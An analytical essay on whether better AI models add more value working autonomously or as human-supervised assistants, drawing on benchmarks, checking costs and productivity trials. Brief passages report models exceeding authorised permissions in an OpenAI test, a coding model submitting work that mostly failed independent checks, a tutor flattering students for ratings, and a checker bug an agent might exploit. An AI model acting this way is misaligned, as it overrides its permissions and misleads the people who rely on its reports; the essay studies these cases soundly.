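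Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For the five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao's results are evidence against a falling risk, although they depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with that data. In METR's newer data, whether the risk appears to fall depends on how the human times were obtained.

This matters to a firm because an agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. METR's data lie between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the remainder. If the firm could tell in advance which tasks the agent would always complete, it could leave those to the agent long before the average success rate looked acceptable.

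### Running many copies

The firm can run the overnight program 180 times at once, every night of the year, if it can pay for the computing.

An autonomous system can run many copies at once, which multiplies whatever a better model adds to each run. If a better model makes each run worth $10 more, a system that does a thousand runs a day gains $10,000 a day, while a lawyer who can use only 20 drafts a day, each from one run, gains $200. The copying itself is not a gain from the upgrade, because the old model could be copied too. A better model can also make runs worthwhile that would previously have lost money.

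A better model may also get more done in the same running time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work at a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If we treat the score as a success rate, each copy went from about 0.5 to 1.1 successful tasks per hour of running time, so its output roughly doubled even though the success rate rose by only seven points. A person using the model as an assistant would spend less time waiting for its work but would still need as long to read it.

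The number of copies depends on the supply of chips, which has been growing fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. Epoch AI also reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the same year. No workforce could increase its reading hours nearly as fast as either.

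Demand for computing may grow faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is likely near if current trends continue, particularly for work that requires a model to process a lot of text at once. Agents do a lot of this work. A shortage would raise the price of using the best models, and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. The lawyer's 20 drafts would cost slightly more or come from a slightly weaker model, but a firm planning a million runs might have to cancel most of them. Expensive computing therefore narrows the difference in gains between autonomous systems and human-paced assistants.

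### When a better agent is still worth nothing

An unattended run has to succeed often enough to pay for its failures. Let a correct result be worth *V*, an error that nobody catches cost *L*, and the computing cost *c*. The average value of a run is then *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*, where *p* is now the chance that the whole run succeeds. The firm breaks even when

*p* = (*L* + *c*) / (*V* + *L*).

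Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a correct contract clause is worth $50, an error costs $450 on average, and each run costs $2 in computing. The program is worth running only if it succeeds more than 90.4% of the time. The lawyer handles 20 drafts a day. Reading a draft takes $15 worth of her time, a good draft saves her $50 worth, and she rewrites the bad ones herself.

| Success rate | Assisted work, 20 drafts a day | Unattended work, 180 contracts a night |
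|---|---|---|
| 60% | $300 | $0 (not worth running) |
| 80% | $500 | $0 (not worth running) |
| 95% | $650 | $4,140 |
| 99% | $690 | $7,740 |

The first upgrade, from 60% to 80%, adds $200 a day for the assisted lawyer and nothing for the unattended program. The second adds $150 a day for the lawyer and $4,140 for the program. Assistance gains more from a better model below the threshold, because a person who reads each draft can use the good ones and throw away the rest. Once the model passes the threshold, autonomy gains far more, because the firm can run the program on all the work it has.

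So an upgrade can help people a lot in work where agents remain below the threshold. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. But in METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An agent working alone on evaluation design would have produced nothing of value to them, however much it had improved on earlier models. A researcher might still have found a good idea in one of the rejected designs.

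Other tests suggest that AI performance on much office work is still below the threshold. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The failures were more basic a year earlier, when *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-support agents for a simulated shop selling computer parts. The best of them, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks in December 2025. Weaker models often used the shop's software wrongly, while stronger ones tended to miss what a customer obviously meant. For example, GPT-5 did not classify a message as a return, although the customer wanted a refund and the package had already arrived.

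Companies in 2025 mostly let their agents run only briefly without human help. Ritchie and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of the agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. This limit made sense because, by the compounding formula, an agent with 95% accuracy per step completes ten steps 60% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy does so 90% of the time. The survey is now dated, since the longest time horizons METR has measured have grown many times over since then. But those horizons are for 50% success, so a company that needs 99% need not let its agents run longer.

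The threshold is much lower where a computer can test the result. If a program keeps every bad clause out of contracts, a failed run costs only the $2 of computing, and the firm breaks even at a success rate of 4%. The firm can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Repetition doesn't help on tasks that the model always fails. Autonomous systems should therefore start to gain earlier in mathematics and software, where such tests are common, than in work that only a person can check.

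### Other limits on autonomous work

The more an error costs, the later the threshold comes. If a bad clause cost the firm $10,000 instead of $450, the program would need to succeed more than 99.5% of the time. Some errors are much more serious than a bad clause. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This kind of improvement helps unattended work more, because a person approving each step could have stopped the older model. It can also happen within a single generation of models, so the threshold may fall abruptly too.

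Slow physical work limits both autonomous systems and human-paced assistants. Liang notes that clinical trials would take years even if an AI system designed the perfect drug in seconds. If laboratory work takes up 80% of a project's time, doing everything else instantly makes the project only 1.25 times as fast, whether or not a person reads each result. A better model could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them more wisely, but it could also advise a scientist on which ones to run.

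A firm can also run out of work, as the hospital with 40 new patients a day would. In the invented contract-clause example, raising the success rate from 99% to 100% would add only $900 a night. Further gains would have to come from jobs that nobody does now because a person's time costs too much, such as rereading every contract a client has signed whenever the law changes.

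## Does the need to check the work bring the human limit back?

If a lawyer has to read all 180 of the overnight program's contracts in the morning, her reading speed still limits what the firm gains. So the case for autonomy depends on how much of the work people have to check, and on whether that amount grows as the program does more.

Two theories from early 2026 give different answers. In one, a person checks only the end of a long piece of work, and a better AI model can save most of her time. In the other, every part of the work needs some human attention, so human effort grows in proportion to the amount of work, no matter how good the model is.

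### Checking only the end

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and review the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a *chain*, using each result in the next step, so that the person reviews only the final result. In their example, a data scientist chooses a business question, AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report, and the data scientist reviews only the report.

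Suppose a person needs time *t* to instruct the AI and check what comes back. If the AI succeeds at a step with probability *q*, she has to try 1/*q* times on average, which takes *t*/*q*. A chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so its expected human time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

The *t* on top is the time for the last step alone. Adding a step to the chain lowers the chance of success but does not make each check longer.

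Consider a job of ten steps, and a better model that raises the success rate of each step from 90% to 99%.

| | 90% per step | 99% per step | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 11.1*t* | 10.1*t* | 9% |
| Check only the end | 2.87*t* | 1.11*t* | 61% |

A person who checks every step spends at least 10*t* per job even with a perfect model, so the upgrade can save her only the repeat checks. If she checks only the end, the upgrade removes most of her checks, because the chain fails about two times in three with the weaker model and one time in ten with the stronger. The upgrade lets her finish 2.6 times as many jobs a day if she checks only the end, and 1.1 times as many if she checks every step.

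The ten-step chain is then close to its limit, because checking it would still take *t* even with a perfect model. To gain much more, the firm has to give the AI longer chains. By the same formula, the chain length that uses the least human time per step is about ten steps when the model gets 90% of steps right and about 100 when it gets 99% right. If each check takes six minutes, an hour of checking then gets through about 35 steps with the weaker model and 366 with the stronger. If a person checked every step separately, an hour would get through 9 steps with the weaker model and 9.9 with the stronger.

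These figures rely on two generous assumptions: that the final check takes no longer when the chain has more steps, and that the person always recognises a failure and runs the chain again.

### Why gains might come suddenly

In this theory, a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because having a person do it would split the chain in two and add another result to check. The extra check could cost more than the AI's mistakes. As the AI improves, the firm can therefore switch to a very different arrangement.

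Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step job. The first step is short but needs an expensive expert and is hard for AI. The second takes longer, needs less skill and is easy for AI. They measure the AI's quality by its chance of success at the easy step, and its chance at the hard step is that number to the sixth power. The costs below follow from their formulas.

| Chance of success at the easy step | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
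|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | People do both steps | 18 |
| 0.5 | AI does the easy step | 14 |
| 0.75 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | AI does both, with one check at the end | 4.2 |
| 1 | AI does both, with one check at the end | 2 |

The firm switches at about 0.25 and again at about 0.77. After the second switch, its costs fall more than 30 times as fast as before, though they do not jump at the switch itself. An improvement from 0.5 to 0.75 saves 1.3, and a smaller one from 0.75 to 0.9 saves 8.5. If real firms behave like this, a study of one upgrade could find almost no benefit from autonomy even when the next upgrade would bring a very large benefit.

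After the second switch, the firm no longer needs the expert, because a less skilled worker checks the end of the chain. The example assumes that this worker can tell whether the AI did the expert's step correctly. In many jobs she couldn't, and the firm would have to keep paying the expert to check.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person five minutes to do or one minute to check. AI always gets the five easy steps right but succeeds at the five hard ones only a tenth of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best arrangement takes 30 minutes, because a person must check each easy step separately. If the easy steps come together, AI can do them as one chain that needs only one check, and the job takes 26 minutes.

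Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in about 18,000 tasks from 872 American occupations. They combined people's ratings of which tasks AI could speed up with Anthropic's records of which tasks people used Claude for. An AI model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a likely order. They tested three predictions:

- **AI tasks come in runs.** The average run of neighbouring AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long. That was well above the averages in 1,000 versions of the data with the tasks in random order.
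- **Scattered tasks get less AI.** Supervisors of firefighters, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, and AI could speed up 32% of them in each job. People used AI for more of the tasks where those 32% were closer together. Across all occupations, the link was clear only under a broad definition of what AI could speed up.
- **Neighbours matter.** Among similar tasks in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for one if they also used it for the task just before or after. Each such neighbour added 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers took into account.

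These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, and Demirer and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. An average of 1.45 tasks per run means more than half the runs were single tasks, which are not really chains. When the researchers counted only tasks that people had handed over completely, the effect of neighbours was smaller and often statistically insignificant. Neighbouring tasks may also be similar, so people may use AI for both simply because it is good at that kind of work. None of the tests compares an older AI model with a newer one, so they cannot show that chains gain more from an upgrade.

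### If longer work takes longer to check

If the person has to go back through all ten steps at the end, checking the chain once takes 10*t* instead of *t*. The chain then takes 28.7*t* of human time with the weaker model and 11.1*t* with the stronger, a cut of 61%. Checking step by step takes 11.1*t* and 10.1*t*, which is less than the chain takes with either model. A sensible firm would therefore check step by step, and the upgrade would save it only 9% of the human time.

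Much real work probably falls between these extremes. The next table shows what happens if a firm can choose to check either every step or only the end.

| Time to check the finished chain once | Least human time at 90% | Least human time at 99% | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 2.87*t* (end only) | 1.11*t* (end only) | 61% |
| 3*t* | 8.60*t* (end only) | 3.32*t* (end only) | 61% |
| 5*t* | 11.1*t* (every step) | 5.53*t* (end only) | 50% |
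| 8*t* | 11.1*t* (every step) | 8.85*t* (end only) | 20% |
| 10*t* | 11.1*t* (every step) | 10.1*t* (every step) | 9% |

With the weaker model, leaving the AI alone until the end saves time only if the final check takes less than 39% as long as ten separate checks. With the stronger model, the threshold is 91%. So a better model can make unattended work worthwhile even when someone has to reread most of it, although the time saved is then modest.

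Liang makes an assumption like the one in the last row. Liang's theory of the "novelty bottleneck" treats a job as *E* separate decisions and gives the human effort as

*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*.

Here *ν* is the share of decisions in which the AI cannot predict the person's wishes, and the other terms are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the job. Every term is measured per decision, so a job with twice as many decisions takes twice the effort.

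Liang concludes that better agents lower the coefficient (the sum in brackets) but do not change how effort scales with the size of the job. In simulated jobs of 10 to 5,000 decisions, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to size for both strong and weak agents. Liang acknowledges that this is not independent evidence, because the simulations only work out the consequences of the assumptions, and calls the equation "essentially bookkeeping".

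The coefficient, meaning the human effort per unit of work, matters more for comparing the gains from an upgrade than how fast effort grows with job size. If the coefficient halves, a person can direct twice as much work, even though effort is still proportional to job size. In the chain theory, human effort also grows in proportion to the work once a job needs several chains, because 1,000 steps need ten times as many checks as 100.

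The two theories disagree about how far the coefficient can fall. In one, human time per step at the best chain lengths falls from 0.287*t* to 0.027*t* when the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as errors disappear. In Liang's, as in the simulation described earlier, effort per decision stops falling once the mistakes are gone, unless the AI also gets better at predicting what the person wants and the person trusts it enough to stop checking its work.

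Liang lists the conditions under which the theory would fail:

- **A machine can check the result.** The human effort of checking then need not grow with the job.
- **The person has no preferences about how the AI does the job.** Someone might give an agent $10,000 and ask for an app that earns $100,000 a year. Stating and checking that goal takes a moment.
- **One instruction settles many later decisions.** Liang thinks this could save a great deal of effort, but that total effort would still grow almost as fast as the job.
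- **The agent learns during the job.** If it needed fewer and fewer instructions as it went on, a job 500 times as long might need only about three times as many.

Liang thinks learning during the job is the most likely way for the theory to fail, and in March 2026 knew of no system that learned this way. But an agent can need fewer instructions without changing its underlying model. If it notes each correction the lawyer makes and rereads the notes before the next contract, the lawyer will not have to repeat them.

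Liang is more doubtful about people who say they care only about the result. The owner of the app may find she won't accept a product that is legally dubious or that collapses after six months. Each requirement she discovers becomes another instruction, and a long job gives her more chances to discover them.

### Which work can people judge from the end?

The chain theory fits best when the finished work shows everything that matters. If a program adds a clause to a contract, the lawyer can judge the clause by reading it in context. She doesn't need to know how the program searched for the right place or how many drafts it threw away.

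Demirer and colleagues assume that the data scientist needs the same effort to check the report whether or not AI also fetched the data. This assumption fits less well when a mistake leaves no trace in the result. If the AI fetched last year's sales by mistake, the report might be clear and well argued but still wrong. To notice, the data scientist would have to open the data, which takes longer, or already have a good idea of what the sales should be.

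The same difficulty arises when an agent reviews a company's records before a purchase. If the agent overlooks a lease, the lease will be missing from its report. The buyer's lawyer can confirm every statement in the report and still miss the omission. To rule out omissions, she would have to go through the records herself, which takes longer the more records there are.

The length of the result also matters, apart from the number of steps. An agent might spend a thousand steps finding one court decision that wins a case, and the lawyer could read it in an hour. If the agent spent those steps writing a thousand pages of contracts, she would need weeks to read them. Long searches with short answers therefore suit unattended work much better than writing long documents does, even if the AI is equally reliable at both.

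### When a machine does the checking

A result's length is not an obstacle if a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the new version in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The new version has 13 million lines, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it.

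Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to see how far Claude could get, and a small team started the run. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, apart from occasional comments on priorities or encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them.

The run used Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) explains that the platform arranges mathematical statements in a tree and links them with Lean proofs. Agents can work on many branches at once, and the platform tracks which theorems depend on which. The finished tree contained 29,500 intermediate theorems.

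Here, one failed step does not ruin the whole job, as it can in a long chain. If an agent fails to prove a theorem, Lean rejects the attempt and the agent can try again, while the thousands of theorems already proved stay valid. Lean checks every step, as in the careful version of the ten-step job, but the checks use computer time instead of human time. A badly chosen intermediate statement can waste the agents' effort, but it cannot make the final theorem false if the rest of the proof passes.

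The model may matter less here than the ability to run many copies of it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools and a shared database. No person could have read all of the agents' output as they produced it.

Fermat's Last Theorem was an unusually good case for letting AI work alone, because the goal fits in one line and mathematicians already knew how to prove it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a project to formalise a proof by hand. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he explains that the agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument from 1995. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard had a five-year grant for the project and says that we learn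 nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what computers can now formalise.

Even in mathematics, people have to trust the software that checks the proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in Lean that made it accept a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one. The bug doesn't show that the 13-million-line proof is wrong, and others can recheck that proof because Anthropic published it. But an agent that searches hard for anything the checker will accept might find such a bug before people do.

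Fixing the checker takes human effort too, but people need to do it only once, rather than read every proof that relies on the checker. They then only have to make sure the computer checks the right thing. For Fermat's theorem, that means reading one line. For a contract, a computer can confirm a clause matches the firm's template, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the template suits the client.

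### One person supervising several agents

Where no machine can do the checking, a firm can still let one person supervise several agents. Olsen and Goodrich, who studied how people control robots, proposed a formula for how many one person can handle. If an agent can work usefully for a time *N* before it needs attention, and each interruption takes the person a time *I*, then

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I*.

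If an agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a lawyer's time, the lawyer can supervise four agents, a fan-out of four. While she deals with one, the other three keep working. If a better model can work for an hour and still needs only 10 minutes of her time, she can supervise seven. But if she needs 20 minutes to check the hour's work, because there is twice as much of it, she can still supervise only four.

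So fan-out grows with better models only if the checking grows more slowly than the work. Even then, fan-out doesn't measure value. Suppose a new model does the same 30 minutes of work in 15. Each agent now needs the lawyer sooner, so she can supervise only two or three at once, but they produce as much as the four did before because she is checking at full speed in both cases.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how many agents she could manage, because it assumes that they never need her at the same moment and that she can switch between contracts without having to remember where she was. In practice, some agents would wait in a queue, and she might see a mistake only after she had forgotten what she asked for.

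When several people each supervise agents, they also have to fit their results together. In Liang's invented example, agents make each person ten times as productive. The best team size falls from 100 people to about 18, because everyone has far more of their colleagues' output to deal with. The team finishes the job in 55% of the original time, rather than 10%. These numbers depend entirely on how much coordination Liang assumes, but the example shows how coordination between people can bring the human limit back even when each person supervises their own agents well.

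### Releasing work unchecked

Firms can also escape the human limit by not checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a firm that uses AI for a task when that costs less than a worker's wage. The firm checks the result only if the check costs less than a set budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two conditions divide work into four kinds.

| | Checking fits the budget | Checking exceeds the budget |
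|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than a worker** | AI does it and people check | AI does it and nobody checks |
| **AI costs more than a worker** | People do it and others can check | People do it and nobody can afford to check |

As computing gets cheaper, more work moves into the top row. Checking does not get cheaper in the same way, because it needs experienced people and some mistakes are slow to appear. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good choice. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the top right-hand box to grow.

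A firm saves money by skipping any check that costs more than the errors it would prevent, even if the check costs less than the work itself. In the earlier example, reading a clause took $15 of a lawyer's time and an error cost $450. If the AI gets 80% of clauses right, reading each one prevents an average loss of $90, so the check is well worthwhile. At 99%, reading prevents an average loss of only $4.50, so the firm should stop. The break-even success rate is about 97%.

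But suppose the firm pays only a tenth of the cost of an error, and its clients bear the rest. Reading now saves the firm $45 per error instead of $450, so it has a reason to stop reading once the AI gets 67% of clauses right. Between 67% and 97%, releasing unchecked work costs the clients more than it saves the firm. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose stricter liability and compulsory insurance, because having to pay for the errors would make firms willing to spend more on checks.

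### Value that only appears to be there

Unchecked work can look valuable until someone discovers the errors. Suppose the firm in the same example releases all 180 clauses every night. Before anyone notices an error, the accounts show a gain of $48 per clause after computing costs, whether the clause is right or wrong.

| Success rate | Value in the accounts | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8,640 a night | −$9,360 a night |
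| 95% | $8,640 a night | $4,140 a night |
| 99% | $8,640 a night | $7,740 a night |

Hidden errors also distort the measured gain from an upgrade. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% is worth $13,500 a night here, but the accounts would not change. They would improve if the new model led the firm to release ten times as many clauses, even if the model were no more accurate. At an 80% success rate, the firm would then appear to make $86,400 a night while it caused a loss of $93,600. A study that counts finished contracts could therefore find a large gain from autonomy where there is a loss, or miss a real gain.

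Catalini and colleagues call such work "counterfeit utility". Their examples include an AI tutor that keeps students happy by giving them the answers, so that its ratings rise while the students learn less, and an automated fund that earns steady profits by taking a small risk of a huge loss. They don't estimate how much AI output is like this. They explain why firms might produce it, but they don't show that it is already common enough to cancel out the gains from autonomous work.

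In software, researchers can sometimes measure the gap between apparent and real success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes tests of four AI models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the problem in only 44%.

A firm could try to close this gap by having a second AI model check the first. This can help a lot if the two make different mistakes. If 20% of clauses are wrong and the second model catches nine errors in ten, only 2% of clauses will still be wrong. But if both models misunderstand the law in the same way, the second might catch only three errors in ten, leaving 14% of clauses wrong. Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will trust such checks too much, because the number of checked clauses is the same in both cases.

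Human checking may also become scarcer. People usually learn to spot mistakes by doing the work themselves for years, and Catalini and colleagues point out that AI is taking over the work that beginners do. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to other workers. It will take years to find out whether this drop in employment leads to worse checking. Firms could also train beginners on simulated cases, which AI could make cheaply.

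The lawyer can estimate the accuracy of unattended work in less time by checking a random sample. The earlier test of 352 drafts in a row without an error works about equally well whether the drafts are sampled from 10,000 contracts or a million. Her checking time therefore stays almost the same as the work grows, although she will not find most of the individual errors. Sampling suits clauses that the firm can correct later, but it would be a poor way to approve surgery, where errors can be permanent. She would need a new sample after each upgrade, because the new model may make different mistakes.

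## How much more do people achieve when their assistant improves?

Reading and checking limit what people can do with an assistant, but only experiments can show how much people gain. Most experiments compare people who have an AI model with people who have none, which shows whether assistance helps but not how much more a better model would help. To measure that, researchers have to give people models of different strengths for the same tasks. The few who have done so found that people usually work faster with better models, but the size of the gain varies widely and the finished work does not always improve.

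### Giving people models of different strengths

In the experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali assigned the models at random. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating suppliers' contracts. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, and another $15 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

Participants without AI earned $0.73 a minute, including bonuses, while those with AI earned $1.79. About half of the increase came from faster work and half from better work. Newer models seemed to increase the gain further. With each year of model progress, task time fell by 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task, and participants earned about $26 an hour more.

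These yearly figures may be too high. Merali dated each model by the months since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and gave the participants without AI a date of zero. Part of the yearly gain may therefore come from having a model at all, rather than from having a newer one. Merali also compared the models by the computation used to train them. A tenfold increase in computation cut task time by about 6%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 31% of the time.

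The gains also depended on the kind of task.

| | Analytical tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay per minute from having any model | $1.58 | $0.34 (could be chance) |
| Fall in task time per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8% (could be chance) |

In a typical multi-step task, a participant made a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailed it to someone. Merali calls such tasks "agentic", but nobody in the experiment used an agent, so the results don't show that agents gain less from better models. The models could only exchange text with the participants, who had to do the work in the spreadsheet and email program themselves. A better model would not have made that part faster, which limits how much time it could save on the whole task, as Amdahl's law predicts.

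Merali's earlier experiment, with 300 professional translators, found clearer gains. A tenfold increase in training computation made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Their grades for quality also rose slightly, by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones, perhaps because skilled translators have less to learn from a good draft.

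Both experiments are now old by the standards of AI. METR also assigned models at random in its pilot study of November 2026. People speeding up a program reached the same result 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. The two models came out less than a year apart, which makes this gain far larger than Merali's 8% a year. But METR counted only the time in which people were active, so the gain may include work that Fable 5 did while nobody was watching. Speeding up a program also suits AI unusually well, because the computer can time each attempt.

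The same two models have also attempted whole freelance projects alone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports their results on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark in which human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. The evaluators judged Opus 4.6's work to be at least as good in 4.17% of projects, and Fable 5's in 16.1%. So the success rate of the model working alone nearly quadrupled, while people using the same models became 1.8 times as fast.

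This is about the closest current evidence comes to comparing both modes across one upgrade between recent models, and it favours the percentage reading of the claim. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks differed, one result is a success rate and the other a speed, and Fable 5 had better software around it than Opus 4.6.

The evidence gives less support to the absolute reading. A client who gave Fable 5 a hundred of these projects would get about 16 good results and 84 inadequate ones, and someone would have to find the 16. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for this, tuned to agree with human evaluators about four earlier models, but it badly overrated the two newest. For now, people have to do the sorting, and the cost of their time reduces what the client gains from the better agent.

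### What expert review leaves of the gain

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark also lets us compare the two uses. Besides the speedups given earlier, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much cheaper each model would make a task, with and without expert review. They also considered an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

| Model | Saving without review | Saving with review, one draft | Saving with review, repeated drafts |
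|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A figure below 1 means that asking the model for a draft costs more than having the expert work alone, as it would with GPT-4o.

Review removes almost all of the apparent saving, but the gap between the apparent saving and what remains after review narrows as models improve, from a factor of about 5,700 for GPT-4o to about 400 for GPT-5. Newer models cost more to run, which lowers the first column, and leave the expert with less to redo, which raises the other two. With repeated drafts, the saving rises roughly in proportion to the share of drafts that are good enough, up to the point where every draft is.

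A useless draft counts as finished work in the first column, so that column does not measure value, and we cannot conclude that assistance gained and autonomy lost. To compare the value of the two uses, we also need to know how much harm a bad draft does when nobody reviews it.

An expert's work on one of these tasks cost $361 on average, and assessing a draft cost $86. Suppose a draft that beats the expert's version is worth $361 and any other draft is worth nothing. Suppose also that an expert reviewer catches every bad draft, while a firm that skips the review suffers some harm from each one. The next table shows how much the firm gains per task when it replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, if it never uses a model at a loss.

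| Average harm from a bad draft | Gain with review | Gain without review |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $54 | $95 |
| $100 | $54 | $79 |
| $200 | $54 | $18 |
| $300 | $54 | $0 |

Unreviewed work gains more from this upgrade than reviewed work if a bad draft does less than about $141 of harm on average, and gains less if the harm is greater.

Rare disasters could determine whether a firm gains from using GPT-5 without review. Other experts rated about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic. A catastrophic draft might insult a customer or give a patient the wrong diagnosis. If each catastrophic draft cost $10,000 and the other losing drafts did no harm, the average cost per losing draft would be $300, and the firm would gain nothing from using GPT-5 without review. But many losing drafts were usable, so counting them as worthless makes unreviewed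 work look worse than it was.

The next upgrade could reverse the result. If a later model beat the expert 80% of the time, switching to it from GPT-5 would add about $148 per task with review. Without review, it would add about $228, even if a bad draft did $300 of harm. The firm could also run the unreviewed model on far more tasks. The invented contract example showed the same threshold effects, but here the work's costs and the first two models' success rates come from real tests.

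The calculation overestimates the reviewers, who would miss some bad drafts. In GDPval, two human experts comparing the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In the best-known trial of AI assistance, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

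The trial compared AI with no AI, so it didn't measure what a better model would have added. It also found that people can badly misjudge their own gains. According to METR (2026), the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points on average.

Lack of practice with the tools might explain part of the slowdown. Simon Willison's blog quotes a reply from one of the trial's researchers, who agreed that people might keep learning new skills for hundreds of hours and that the study could not settle the matter. The researcher added that very experienced users might have become worse at working without AI, in which case a trial comparing their work with and without it would make AI look better than it is.

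METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the trial's results.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
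| Ten original developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so even at face value the results are compatible with no speedup. The main problem was that many developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more developers.

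METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much that help increased.

Even a perfect version of this trial would not isolate the effect of a better model, because the way developers used AI changed along with the models. During 2025, they moved from assistants that suggest code to agents that write whole changes. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

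As trials have become harder to run, METR has also turned to surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise be worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a week without making the project much better. Studies that measure only speed can therefore overstate the gains from assistance.

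The survey's respondents also estimated the value multiplier for different years, which comes closer to measuring the effect of better tools. The median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026, and an expected 2.5 for March 2027. If these estimates are right, one year of progress raised the value of respondents' work by about 54%, and the next will raise it by another 25%.

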